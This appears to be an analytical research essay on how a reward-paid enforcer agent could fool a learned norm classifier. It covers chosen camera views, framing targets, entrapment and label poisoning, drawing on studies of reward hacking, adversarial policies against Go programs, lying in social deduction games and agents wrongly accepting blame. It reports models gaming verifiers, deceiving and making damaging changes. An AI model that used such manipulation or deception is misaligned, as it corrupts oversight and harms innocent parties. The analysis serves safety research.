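Training with the lax verifier produced a worse model than exact training in all ten replication runs, though by varying amounts. Some other flawed verifiers in the same study, including a language-model judge, did no harm.

A verifier that scores better on a fixed test can also be easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to check mathematical answers, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. When this verifier was used to train another model, its rewards diverged from a stronger judge's scores after about 450 iterations. The model being trained had learned to earn reward by submitting a single bracket or a long string of gibberish.

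But Huang and colleagues also tested a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. The reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the stronger judge's score throughout training. This could be mildly reassuring, since the CNM classifier also gives its verdict without written reasoning, but the classifier reads images of a game and has no correct answer to compare them with. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, calls the question of how far a policy can be optimised against a learned verifier "largely undeveloped" in robotics.

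*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts in this literature. In the first, training is robust to false positives, and a model hacks only as much as it already tended to. In the second, training amplifies the false positives. The results above suggest that each account is right for some verifiers.

### What limits the incentive

Retaliation would reduce the profit from manipulation. In the worked example, manipulation raises the chance of a shot at an innocent target by 0.38. If each such shot had a probability ρ of provoking a response that took 10 points from the enforcer (the deduction for a second hit in the CNM's games), the net gain from manipulation would be 0.28 − 3.8ρ, which reaches zero when ρ is about 7%. But guilty targets can retaliate too, so the threat of retaliation would also discourage honest enforcement.

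The enforcer also has to discover the trick. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent has tried, and arranging an incriminating scene may take several steps that earn no reward themselves. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular phrase. When the models rarely used the phrase at the start and tended to use it in wrong answers, they used it less as training went on and never exploited the error. Huang and colleagues found that their verifier was easy to fool with hand-written tricks before they fine-tuned it, but they saw no hacking when they trained a model with that version. They suspect that the model was too weak to find the tricks.

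Errors that are easy to reach can spread quickly. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the correct value, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Halving the accepted range to cover only one side of the correct value lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results.

An enforcer may be less likely to learn manipulation because honest enforcement is rewarding first. Early in training, agents explore most and violators are plentiful, so the enforcer does well by punishing them. By the time violations are rare and manipulation becomes more rewarding, the enforcer may have settled on honest enforcement. This is conjecture, and a later change to the game or a more capable learner could restart the search for better strategies.

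### Private enforcers and thief-takers

Economists have studied the same incentive in people. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, modelled a system in which private enforcers catch offenders and keep the fines. They recognised that an enforcer paid for convictions can gain by getting innocent people convicted. The court takes the place of the violation classifier, and its verdict triggers the payment.

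England once ran a version of this system. A statute of 1692 paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, more than many labourers earned in a year. In the early 1750s, a gang of thief-takers led by Stephen MacDaniel collected such rewards through false testimony. Joshua Kidden was hanged in 1754 for a robbery the gang had invented. The gang also tempted people into committing real robberies, a tactic that an enforcer could copy. A constable, Joseph Cox, exposed them later that year.

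Modern programmes that pay whistleblowers carry a similar risk. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) modelled it in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* and concluded that large rewards can work if the penalties for false reports are severe enough and the courts accurate enough. The CNM has no such penalty. β resembles a charge for losing a case, whereas a penalty for false reporting applies when someone later establishes that the accusation was false, even if the court believed it at first. Audits could supply such a penalty and reverse the incentive.

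MacDaniel's gang was paid in a similar way to these agents, but it understood what a court would believe and planned accordingly. A reinforcement learner would have to try an effective manipulation by chance before reward could reinforce it.

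## Choosing and arranging what the classifier sees

An enforcer can get an innocent target flagged without touching it. It can circle the target until the classifier reports a violation, wait for a moment when the target happens to look guilty, or change something else in the scene. Each of these produces an *engineered observation*, a view or scene that the enforcer has chosen or arranged so that the classifier reports a violation, without acting on the target. (Changing the target itself, or the traces attached to it, would be framing.)

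The CNM's design allows all of this, but that conclusion is derived from the published architecture. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test whether their agents manipulated the classifier in this way, and they do not report that any did.

### What the enforcer controls in the frame

The classifier's input is the enforcer's view, a square of 11 by 11 cells that turns with the enforcer. The beam reaches three cells forward in three columns, so a motionless target can be in range at roughly nine positions relative to the enforcer. The enforcer can also face it from four directions, which gives about 36 views of the same innocent agent. The enforcer needs only one that the classifier mistakes for a view of a violator, and it can try again whenever the scene changes.

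Several agents may be in view at once, and the input doesn't show which of them the enforcer is about to hit. Suppose a planter stands directly in front of the enforcer with a grey free-rider just behind it. The picture shows a free-rider within range, so the classifier may well output more than 0.5. But the beam stops at the first agent it meets, so the enforcer earns α for hitting the planter.

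More training data would not necessarily fix this. Under the paper's formal definition, such a shot adds two entries to the public record, one for each agent in range. Both entries contain the same picture, but z = 1 for the planter and z = 0 for the free-rider, so no function of the picture alone can fit both.

The enforcer can also exploit whatever cue the classifier has learned. Vinitsky and colleagues thought the cue might be a visible berry that agents could compete for. If so, an enforcer could turn until a berry came into view near an innocent target. Agents in Allelopathic Harvest can also recolour berry sites up to three cells away, so if the classifier associates stray red berries with violations, an enforcer could plant one beside its neighbour.

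The enforcer's own appearance might also affect the classifier's output. The enforcer's view extends one cell behind it, so it appears in its own picture, and the classifier learned from pictures that contain the agents who fired. If grey agents did most of the shooting early in training, a grey shooter might raise the classifier's output, and an enforcer can often turn itself grey by eating. This is conjecture, since nobody has examined which parts of the picture the classifier uses.

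Timing may be the easiest thing to exploit, because a single frame cannot show what came before it. When the most common colour covers half the sites in Allelopathic Harvest, a planter that eats one berry has a 50% chance of turning grey. After three berries in a row, the chance is 87.5%. Once grey, it stays grey until it plants again. If a hard-working planter is grey for a tenth of the time, an enforcer that fired at random moments would hit it while grey with 10% of its shots, but one that waited for it to turn grey could do so every time, even though the planter behaved the same way in both cases.

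Vinitsky and colleagues propose that a later version of the CNM could judge short video clips so that it could learn other kinds of norms. A long enough clip would also show the planter's earlier work. But the enforcer would still control what was filmed, and could arrive after the planting was over.

### Knowing the verdict before firing

The enforcer's policy receives the classifier's verdict before it acts, so the enforcer can keep changing its view and fire only when the verdict is a flag and somebody is in range. It loses only a little time when a view doesn't produce a flag.

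The input could also help agents discover manipulations that take several unrewarded steps. Honest enforcement already teaches the agent to fire when the input is 1, so a 1 near a target comes to predict reward. The agents learn with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates future reward. The critic's estimate should rise as soon as the input changes to 1, which reinforces the turn or step just before it and gives the agent useful feedback on its choice of view before it fires.

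A short delay hardly reduces the incentive. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, and one fifty steps away keeps 61%.

The enforcer also has a long time to practise against a fixed classifier. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents train for at least 350 million steps after the classifier stops learning, and a trick that fools it during that time will keep working. But the agents' planting had mostly settled by then, and their search for new ways to earn reward may have slowed too.

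Removing the verdict from the policy's input would make manipulation riskier but might not prevent it. The policy receives nearly the same pictures as the classifier and processes them with the same type of network, so it could learn to predict the verdict.

### Why blocking gradients does not prevent manipulation

A gradient shows which way to change each of a network's weights to increase or decrease some quantity. The CNM's stop-gradient operation keeps reward training from using gradients to change the classifier, which may look like a defence against manipulation.

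But an agent does not need gradients from the classifier to learn which situations it rewards. Actor-critic methods change the policy's weights roughly in the direction

Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is what the agent has observed up to step t, π is the probability that the policy gives to its action aₜ, and Aₜ measures how much better things turned out than the critic expected. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which the method takes only of the policy's own probabilities. The classifier's payment enters through Aₜ as an ordinary number.

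Suppose the enforcer happens to turn left, the verdict changes to 1, and the enforcer fires and earns α. Aₜ is then likely to be positive for the left turn, which makes the enforcer more likely to turn left in similar situations. The calculation does not depend on why the picture changed the verdict.

### Robots that exploit their success classifiers

Robotics researchers met a similar problem when they used learned classifiers to reward robots. A user supplies pictures of a finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster, and a classifier learns to estimate the probability p that a new picture shows success. The robot's reward is log p, which is about −0.1 when p is 0.9 and −4.6 when p is 0.01. The robot gets a high reward for any scene the classifier scores highly, whether or not the mug is on the coaster.

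Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain that a robot can fool a classifier into reporting success by reaching states unlike those in its training data. The robot exploits these false positives because it actively seeks out states with high scores. They say a designer could avoid the problem only by supplying examples of failure from the entire range of possible states. The same reasoning applies to an enforcer, which also controls the camera and profits from false positives, although its classifier judges somebody else rather than the enforcer's own work.

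*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that keeps updating the classifier to counter this. The user first provides examples of success. Three steps then repeat throughout training: the robot acts, the classifier trains to distinguish the user's examples from the states the robot visited, and the robot trains on the updated classifier's reward.

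If a state fools the classifier, the robot visits it more often, and each visit adds another negative example. The score for that state then falls. Genuine successes also enter the data as negatives when the robot achieves them, but the user's examples counteract this. Fu and colleagues give their classifier the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s))

where p is the learned score for state s and action a, and π is the probability that the robot's current policy takes that action. D exceeds one half only when p is larger than π, so an action that the robot takes readily needs a higher score to pass as a success.

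*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software suite for training robots, still includes VICE as a remedy for classifiers that robots can fool. VICE does not transfer directly to a norm classifier, because many of the frames an enforcer visits show real violations.

Singh and colleagues added a second remedy, in which the robot periodically asks a person whether a particular state counts as success. Active learning methods often choose the examples about which a classifier is least certain, but this worked poorly. Asking about the state with the highest score worked better, since a confident false positive is what the robot exploits. Each run on a real robot needed between 25 and 75 questions. The researchers tested four combinations, with ten trials for each result:

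| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions to a person | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed classifier's failures are consistent with exploitation but don't prove it, because the table reports completed tasks, not false positives. In the same researchers' simulations of opening a door and picking up a ball, a reward based on true success, which a robot could not have fooled, also failed in most runs. A reward that appears only at the end gives a learner little guidance, so the other methods may do better partly because their scores rise gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal.

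Fu and colleagues' results also mix the two effects. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal three metres away. On average, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal with a fixed classifier, 0.64 metres with VICE and 1.61 metres with a true success signal. When the robot only had to reach the goal once at any point, it ended 3.93 metres away with the fixed classifier, farther than where it started. VICE's advantage over the true signal cannot come from removing false positives, and Fu and colleagues attribute it to the more gradual reward.

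### Opponents that win by what they show

In robotics, the misled classifier rewards the agent that misleads it, but there is only one agent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied an agent that misleads another through ordinary actions in a shared environment. It used four two-player games between simulated robots: a penalty shootout, a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, and sumo wrestling with human-shaped or four-legged bodies.

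The opponent under attack, called the victim, had trained by playing against earlier versions of its opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The researchers kept the victim's policy fixed and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its weights or internal activity. Its reward depended only on whether it won.

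In the running game, the adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. In human-shaped sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

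To test whether the adversary won through what the victim observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the victim's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. Against a normal opponent, the victim did worse without this information, losing 78% of the running games instead of 47%. But it won 99% against the adversary, which suggests that the adversary had been winning mainly through what the victim saw.

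The adversary had found particular poses that the victim handled badly. Unusual behaviour alone did not explain the result. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the running and sumo games, although they won 30–50% of the penalty shootouts.

These experiments support part of the derivation about the CNM by showing that reinforcement learning can find ways to mislead a network through natural observations, without using that network's gradients or altering its input directly. But the misled network was an opponent's policy, and any mistake that made the runner lose was good enough. An enforcer needs the classifier to make a specific mistake, a false positive about a third party, which may be harder to find. The enforcer can also earn reward by punishing real violators, so it may have less reason to search for such mistakes. Its task is easier in one respect, because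 a single frame that crosses the threshold is enough, whereas the adversary had to disrupt the runner's movements.

The adversary also did better when it controlled more of what the victim observed. It did much worse in four-legged sumo, where the victim's observation included 15 numbers describing the adversary's joints, than in human-shaped sumo, where it included 24. The two bodies differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, an enforcer that moves one cell at a time on a grid may be less able to manipulate what the classifier sees than a robot that can bend every joint.

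### Go programs and attempts to remove the weakness

The victims in the robot games were not especially skilled, so a stronger network might have resisted the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The first adversary tricked KataGo's network into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

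The researchers then added a rule that prevented early passing and trained another adversary. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

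KataGo's error resembles a fooled classifier's more closely than the runner's fall does. Part of its network estimates who will win from a given position. For most of a game that KataGo went on to lose, this estimate put its chance of victory above 99%, and it often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The network was confidently wrong about a position that its opponent had helped to arrange. However, the adversary was rewarded for winning the game, not for causing the false estimate.

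Wang and colleagues' adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position, an advantage the robots' opponents lacked. A CNM enforcer gets the classifier's output only for frames it has reached, but it gets that output at every step. Training an adversary may not be necessary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a multi-agent policy fails, without training an attacker or using gradients.

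KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions that had more than twice as much of this defensive training. A newly trained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Another adversary used a different attack, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. After the developers added both attacks to the training data, a third new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

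Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker won 42% of games against it even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% when the defender searched 512 positions per move. According to the project's web page, *Iterated adversarial training*, that attacker won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence gave substantial protection when the defender searched more deeply. A CNM classifier judges each frame in one pass, so it has no comparable search.

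In another test, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of image-processing network with a vision transformer, which has a different structure. The new program was still vulnerable to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues note that successive ring attacks seem only slightly different to people, yet training against one did not reliably protect the programs against the next.

A designer could similarly retrain a norm classifier on frames that had fooled it. The Go results suggest that this would stop the known tricks and make new ones harder to find, but that enforcers might still find some. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a classifier that diagnoses errors in quantum computers. Training on attacks cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while the classifier's accuracy on ordinary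 data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker then found a weak point that the first had not exploited and used it in most of its successful attacks.

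## Framing the target

An enforcer can also make an innocent target look guilty by acting on the target itself, which is called *framing*. It might obstruct the target's work, change the traces by which others judge it, or turn other agents against it. A better camera angle helps little against framing because the misleading trace is really there. For example, a planter that has turned grey looks grey from every side.

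The colour rule in Allelopathic Harvest shows how framing could work. The calculations below follow from the rules Vinitsky and colleagues published, not from any experiment on framing.

### How a hard-working planter turns grey

The planting beam stops at the first berry it meets, and the agent takes on a colour only if the beam changes that berry's colour. If the berry already has the colour the agent is planting, a grey agent stays grey. An agent can therefore try to plant many times and still look like a free-rider.

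Suppose that red is the most common colour and covers a share m of all sites. An agent spends a share s of its actions trying to plant red and the rest eating. If it aims at random, each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − m. Each berry it eats while coloured turns it grey, also with probability 1 − m. In the long run, the share of these actions after which it is grey is

(1 − s)(1 − m) / [(1 − s)(1 − m) + s(1 − m)] = 1 − s

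An agent that plants four times for every berry it eats (s = 0.8) is grey 20% of the time, whatever the value of m. If the reference standard counts this agent as innocent, a classifier that flagged every grey agent would wrongly flag it 20% of the time. The rule added to stop honest planters from looking guilty makes eating less likely to turn an agent grey as red spreads. For an agent that aims at random, this exactly offsets the growing shortage of berries to recolour.

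### Keeping the planter grey

The offset fails if an enforcer changes the berries around the target. The risk of turning grey depends on all 384 sites, whereas the target's chance of regaining its colour depends on the berries within reach. If a share ℓ of the nearby sites is already red, the target is grey for a share

(1 − s)(1 − m) / [(1 − s)(1 − m) + s(1 − ℓ)]

of the time. With s = 0.8 and m = 0.5, this is 20% when half the nearby sites are red, 33% when three quarters are, and 56% when nine tenths are. If all of them are red, the target stays grey once it has turned, however often it tries to plant.

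The enforcer can cause this by planting red itself. If the target works among 20 sites and 10 are red, the enforcer needs to recolour eight more to make nine tenths of them red. This barely changes m, but it turns the enforcer red. A log of successful plantings would record the work the enforcer had taken from the target as the enforcer's own.

The payoff in this game is small. An enforcer that checked on the target at random moments and fired whenever it was grey would gain about 0.07 points per check from the change, so it would need about 14 checks to make up for missing one ordinary berry. The eight plantings would take at least 22 steps, and the target might walk away in the meantime. But planting red also helps red berries grow, so an enforcer could frame its neighbour as a by-product of useful work.

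Two agents cannot share a cell, so an enforcer could block the target's path even though the game has no push action. It could stand where the only way forward leads across a ripe berry. Agents eat berries by stepping onto them, so a target that kept going would eat the berry and might turn grey.

The freezing beam can also incriminate its target, because a hit leaves a mark that appears in other agents' images. If their classifiers have learned that marked agents tend to get shot, one wrongful shot could cause the next one to earn a reward. In Allelopathic Harvest, a lone enforcer would still end up worse off, since it would lose 0.4 for the first shot and gain 0.2 for the second. But another enforcer that arrived before the mark faded could gain the 0.2 without losing anything. Whether trained classifiers treat the mark this way is conjecture.

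### False appearances, forced violations and entrapment

The planter that stays grey has a *false appearance* of guilt because it shows the usual sign of a violation without having committed one. An enforcer can also produce a real violation.

Suppose a rule forbids eating blue berries. The target moves towards a red berry, and the enforcer recolours it blue in the same step. If the game applies the recolouring first, the target eats a blue berry that was red when it chose to move. This is a *forced violation*, because the enforcer physically caused the forbidden act.

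Now suppose the rule forbids red berries and the target is an agent that prefers them. The enforcer plants a red berry beside the target and waits. The target could walk past but eats the berry. This is *entrapment*, in which the enforcer supplies the temptation and the target commits the violation.

Whether an enforcer has made its target look like a violator or forced it to become one can depend on how the designer words the rule. An enforcer that recolours all the berries around a planter makes the planter break a rule that requires successful planting, but the planter has still complied if the rule only requires agents to try.

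The difference between a forced violation and entrapment is whether the target had a reasonable alternative. If the enforcer surrounded the target with forbidden berries, the target could still obey by not moving. That seems reasonable to expect for three time steps but not for a thousand.

Entrapment is also hard to separate from ordinary enforcement, because some targets would have eaten a forbidden berry anyway. In a simulation, a researcher could restart the game many times from the same state, with and without the planted berry, and compare how often the target breaks the rule.

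A perfectly accurate classifier, meaning one that always agrees with the reference standard, would remove the reward for only some of these tactics:

| | Did the target break the rule? | Would a perfectly accurate classifier pay the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| False appearance | No | No |
| Forced violation | Yes, if the rule considers only the act | Yes, unless the reference standard excuses acts that another agent caused |
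| Entrapment | Yes | Yes |

With such a classifier, an enforcer could still profit by creating violations. If planting a berry raised the chance of a violation from 5% to 60% but lowered the enforcer's score by 0.1 points, an enforcer with α = 1 would gain 0.45 points per attempt on average. MacDaniel's thief-takers used the same tactic.

### Accusing the innocent in social deduction games

An enforcer that can talk may not need to tamper with the target or its traces, because it can persuade others that the target is guilty. Researchers have studied such accusations in social deduction games, where a few players have a secret harmful role and the group votes on whom to expel. The vote takes the place of the violation classifier. A guilty player benefits from a wrongful verdict by surviving, but receives no payment for the punishment.

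*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) placed language models in a text game where players search a locked house for a key while one of them tries to kill the others. After each murder, every survivor makes a statement and then votes on whom to banish. Killers often denied the crime and blamed someone else. In one exchange, an eyewitness named the killer, who replied that the eyewitness was trying to frame her.

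Discussion helped the group overall. When GPT-3.5 played every role, the group banished the killer in 43% of games with discussion and 32% without. But discussion made eyewitnesses controlled by GPT-3 Curie, a weaker model, less reliable. They voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% with it. The killer's lies are a plausible cause, although the longer text could also have confused the weaker model. Eyewitnesses controlled by GPT-3.5 always voted for the killer.

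O'Gara reports how often groups banished the killer. We can't work out the rate of wrongful banishment from that figure, because a killer who escapes banishment may have shifted the blame to an innocent player or killed everyone. The models are also several generations old.

Newer studies mostly use Among Us, a game in which impostors kill crewmates trying to complete tasks. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso released a text version in 2025 as a test environment for deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports that such work found models trained to reason were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reuses the environment to collect examples of lying. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to instruct models in that role to assert falsehoods. This suggests that the lying came mainly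 from the impostor role's incentives rather than from a general habit.

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games with the model Llama 3.2, each with four to eight players. Another model sorted the deceptive statements by type, labeling 91.2% vague or evasive and 2.2% outright falsehoods. Neither type predicted who won. These impostors rarely invented evidence against anyone. Unlike the CNM, the game also announces after each expulsion whether the player was an impostor, so a false accuser risks exposure.

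More capable models accuse more directly. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a three-dimensional version in which eight players, two of them impostors, can see and move as well as talk. Across 192 matches, a language model judge counted 1,610 cases of an impostor answering suspicion with an accusation, about eight per match. It also counted 369 invented eyewitness accounts and 48 cases in which a killer reported its own victim's body.

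These accusations were only weakly associated with winning. The correlation with an impostor victory was 0.16 for counter-accusations and 0.06 for invented testimony, compared with 0.43 for timing a kill to avoid witnesses. Killing itself brings impostors closer to victory, so the last figure partly measures success at killing. In a comparison of six models, the three most successful impostors pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 for the three least successful. Both groups made about seven counter-accusations.

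Crewmates won by voting out both impostors in only 7 of the 192 matches. The main results do not separate guilty from innocent expelled players, so they do not show whether the accusations led to wrongful expulsions.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to studying an enforcer that learns from reward. In one of its sample games, the impostor persuades the other player to vote out an innocent one. In another, the group votes out the impostor despite its counter-accusation. These samples show that wrongful expulsions can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often they do.

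Together, the experiments show that language models will accuse innocent players when their role gives them a reason to. They do not show how often these accusations get an innocent player expelled, the figure that would matter most to an enforcer.

### Two accusers against one target

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when accusers work together. Five language-model agents discussed a question for up to three rounds, and the researchers had instructed two of them to mislead the group. In an attack called *targeted suppression*, those two kept questioning one honest agent, whether or not that agent was right, to destroy its credibility.

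When the two attackers coordinated, the group ended with a wrong answer in 42.8% to 50.6% of cases, depending on the model. For two of the three models, this was well above the rate when the attackers acted independently. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate rose from 31.6% with the stronger of two independent attacks to 42.8%. For Qwen3-235B, it hardly changed, from 47.4% to 47.8%. Coordination therefore seems to help some attackers, but the experiment counted a wrong answer as success. Nobody punished the suppressed agent, and the attackers followed instructions instead of learning the tactic from reward.

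The defence in the same paper gives each agent a trust score, which is the share of messages addressed to the agent that support it. An agent with six supportive messages out of ten has a score of 0.6. If two attackers then send it ten hostile questions, its score falls to 0.3. A classifier that treated distrust as evidence of guilt would flag this victim. Tao and colleagues treat a sudden fall as a possible sign of an attack if the agent receives unusually many hostile messages and most come from a few sources. But several honest agents might criticise one free-rider at once, so the system gives the suspected attackers test questions before isolating them. It detected targeted suppression with 71.4% to 85.4% accuracy across the three models.

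### When the accused agent accepts the blame

An accused agent may supply the missing evidence itself. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested language-model agents on 365 tasks in which they had already done some work correctly or had taken over correct work from earlier. The agents then met a false claim, in a message, file or other source, that this work had caused a later problem. They could find reasons to keep the work but could not get the facts that would have settled whether it was at fault. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

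Across 14 models, agents damaged the correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. They at least partly accepted the blame in 3.53% to 68.73% of runs. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an approved security certificate for a connection error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate setting would disable secure connections. It removed the setting anyway and took the service off the secure web.

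The accusers in these tests earned nothing, and no classifier judged the agents afterwards, but a paid enforcer could exploit both reactions. If the classifier treated admissions as proof, a false accusation could produce a confession that earns the enforcer the reward. If the classifier considered only what agents did, the accusation could still lead the target to break something that had worked. The log would then correctly show that the target caused the outage, so the enforcer might be paid even if the classifier were perfectly accurate.

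False blame was especially effective when it appeared in project files that the agent treated as part of its instructions. In 39.7% of those runs, the agent accepted the blame and made the damaging change. An enforcer that shares a workspace with its target may be able to write to such files.

Some models caused damage even after finding and citing the evidence for their work, as Claude Opus 5 did in 11.52% of runs. An agent can therefore recognise that an accusation lacks support and still act on it.

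Mao and colleagues also tested a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent could undo verified work. With two models across four software setups, the rule reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.89% to 13.15%. But every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that rejected all blame would get a perfect score. The results therefore cannot show whether the rule would also make agents refuse to correct real mistakes.

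## Corrupting the labels the classifier learns from

An enforcer can frame a target by changing the classifier's observations of it. It can also change what the classifier counts as a violation, because a CNM classifier learns from the same sanctions that it later rewards. Each sanction is a training label, and supplying misleading labels to change what a classifier learns is called *label poisoning*.

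Suppose an agent in Allelopathic Harvest zaps neighbours that stand beside a ripe berry so that it can eat the berry itself. Standing there breaks no rule, but each shot enters the public record as disapproval, and all 16 agents train their classifiers on that record. If the agent keeps firing, the classifiers may begin to flag anyone who stands beside a ripe berry. Every agent would then earn α for zapping such neighbours, and each new shot would add another disapproval label to the record.

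The first shots may earn the agent points even if it doesn't know that they train the classifier. An unsupported shot loses it 0.4 points, and eating a berry earns it 1 point, or 2 if the berry has its favourite colour. Firing therefore gains points on average if it raises the agent's chance of eating the berry by more than 40 percentage points, or 20 for a berry of its favourite colour.

This is a new norm by the group's own standard, and the labels are misleading only under a reference standard that counts standing beside a berry as innocent.

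### How few sanctions it takes

The 2021 paper gives one version of the training loss in its main text and another in its appendix, and poisoning is much easier under the appendix version. The calculations here are derived from these formulas, and Vinitsky and colleagues did not test either one against a poisoner.

Under the main text's loss, the classifier's best output is the fraction of opportunities that end in a sanction. If 16 agents have equally many opportunities, eight of them would have to punish the harmless act every time for that output to reach the threshold of 0.5.

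The appendix describes how the researchers trained the classifier in practice. Each update draws 32 sanctions and 1,024 non-sanctions at random, averages the loss over each group separately and adds the two averages. One sampled sanction therefore carries as much weight as 32 sampled non-sanctions. Let x be the share of opportunities in a particular scene that end in a sanction, and q the share across all scenes. The output that minimises the loss is

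Ψ = (x/q) / [x/q + (1 − x)/(1 − q)]

When x equals q, the two terms in the denominator are equal and the output is 0.5. The output is above 0.5 when x is larger than q. The classifier therefore flags any scene that draws more sanctions than average, even if nearly everyone in that scene chooses not to sanction.

The table gives the best output when some of the 16 agents always punish a harmless act and the others never do:

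| Agents that always punish the act | Opportunities that end in a sanction | Output, main-text loss | Output, appendix loss, 3% overall rate | Output, appendix loss, 10% overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

If the overall rate is 3%, a single agent can bring the group's rate above that by punishing the act on just over 48% of its own opportunities. The 3% is illustrative. It matches a training sample in which 32 of 1,056 entries are sanctions, but agents in the games may fire more or less often.

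The enforcer's own shots also raise the overall rate, but they can't cancel the effect, because a scene's sanction rate exceeds the average across all scenes exactly when it exceeds the average across the other scenes. Larger or more violent populations are harder to poison. At an overall rate of 3%, one agent that always fires can change the verdict in a group of up to 33, but in a group of 34 its shots make up only 2.9% of opportunities, which is below the overall rate.

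The example assumes that the act is recognisable from a single frame, that it occurs often enough for the classifier to learn it, and that the network comes close to the best possible output. It also assumes that every agent has the same number of opportunities, which is doubtful. The training record counts an opportunity only when the agent's beam is ready. The beam needs time to recover after each shot, so an agent that fires constantly will have fewer counted opportunities than its neighbours. In the 3% example, that agent would still succeed if it had at least 46% as many counted opportunities as each of the others.

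The example is also conservative because it assumes that no other agent ever punishes the act. If the other 15 agents punish it at the ordinary 3% rate, through random exploration or competition for food, one agent that punishes it slightly more often is enough to raise the classifier's output just above 0.5, though noise in the samples could easily push it back down.

### What happens after the verdict changes

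Once the classifiers flag the act, the reward for punishing it leads the rest of the group to join in. If the other 15 agents come to punish it on half of their opportunities, the group's rate rises to 53%, which would keep the classifiers' output above 0.5 even under the main text's loss. The agent that started the habit could then stop punishing the act, and the classifiers would still flag it.

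The new norm can also displace an old one, which could protect violators that the classifier used to catch. Suppose that free-riders previously drew sanctions on 5% of opportunities, compared with 3% overall. The classifier's output for them was about 0.63, so it flagged them. If the harmless act makes up a tenth of all opportunities and its sanction rate rises to 53%, the overall rate rises to about 8%. The free-riders' rate, still 5%, is now below average, so the classifier's output for them falls to 0.38 and an agent that zaps one loses β.

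Deliberately poisoning the labels is harder for an agent to discover by trial and error than a good camera angle, which earns its reward within a few steps. The classifier learns over many updates, so most of the reward from changing its classifications would arrive long after the shots that caused the change. With the CNM's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value. The learning method also gives an agent no direct credit for changing its own or anyone else's classifier. In these games, bad labels seem more likely to come from agents that fire for other reasons, such as hunger.

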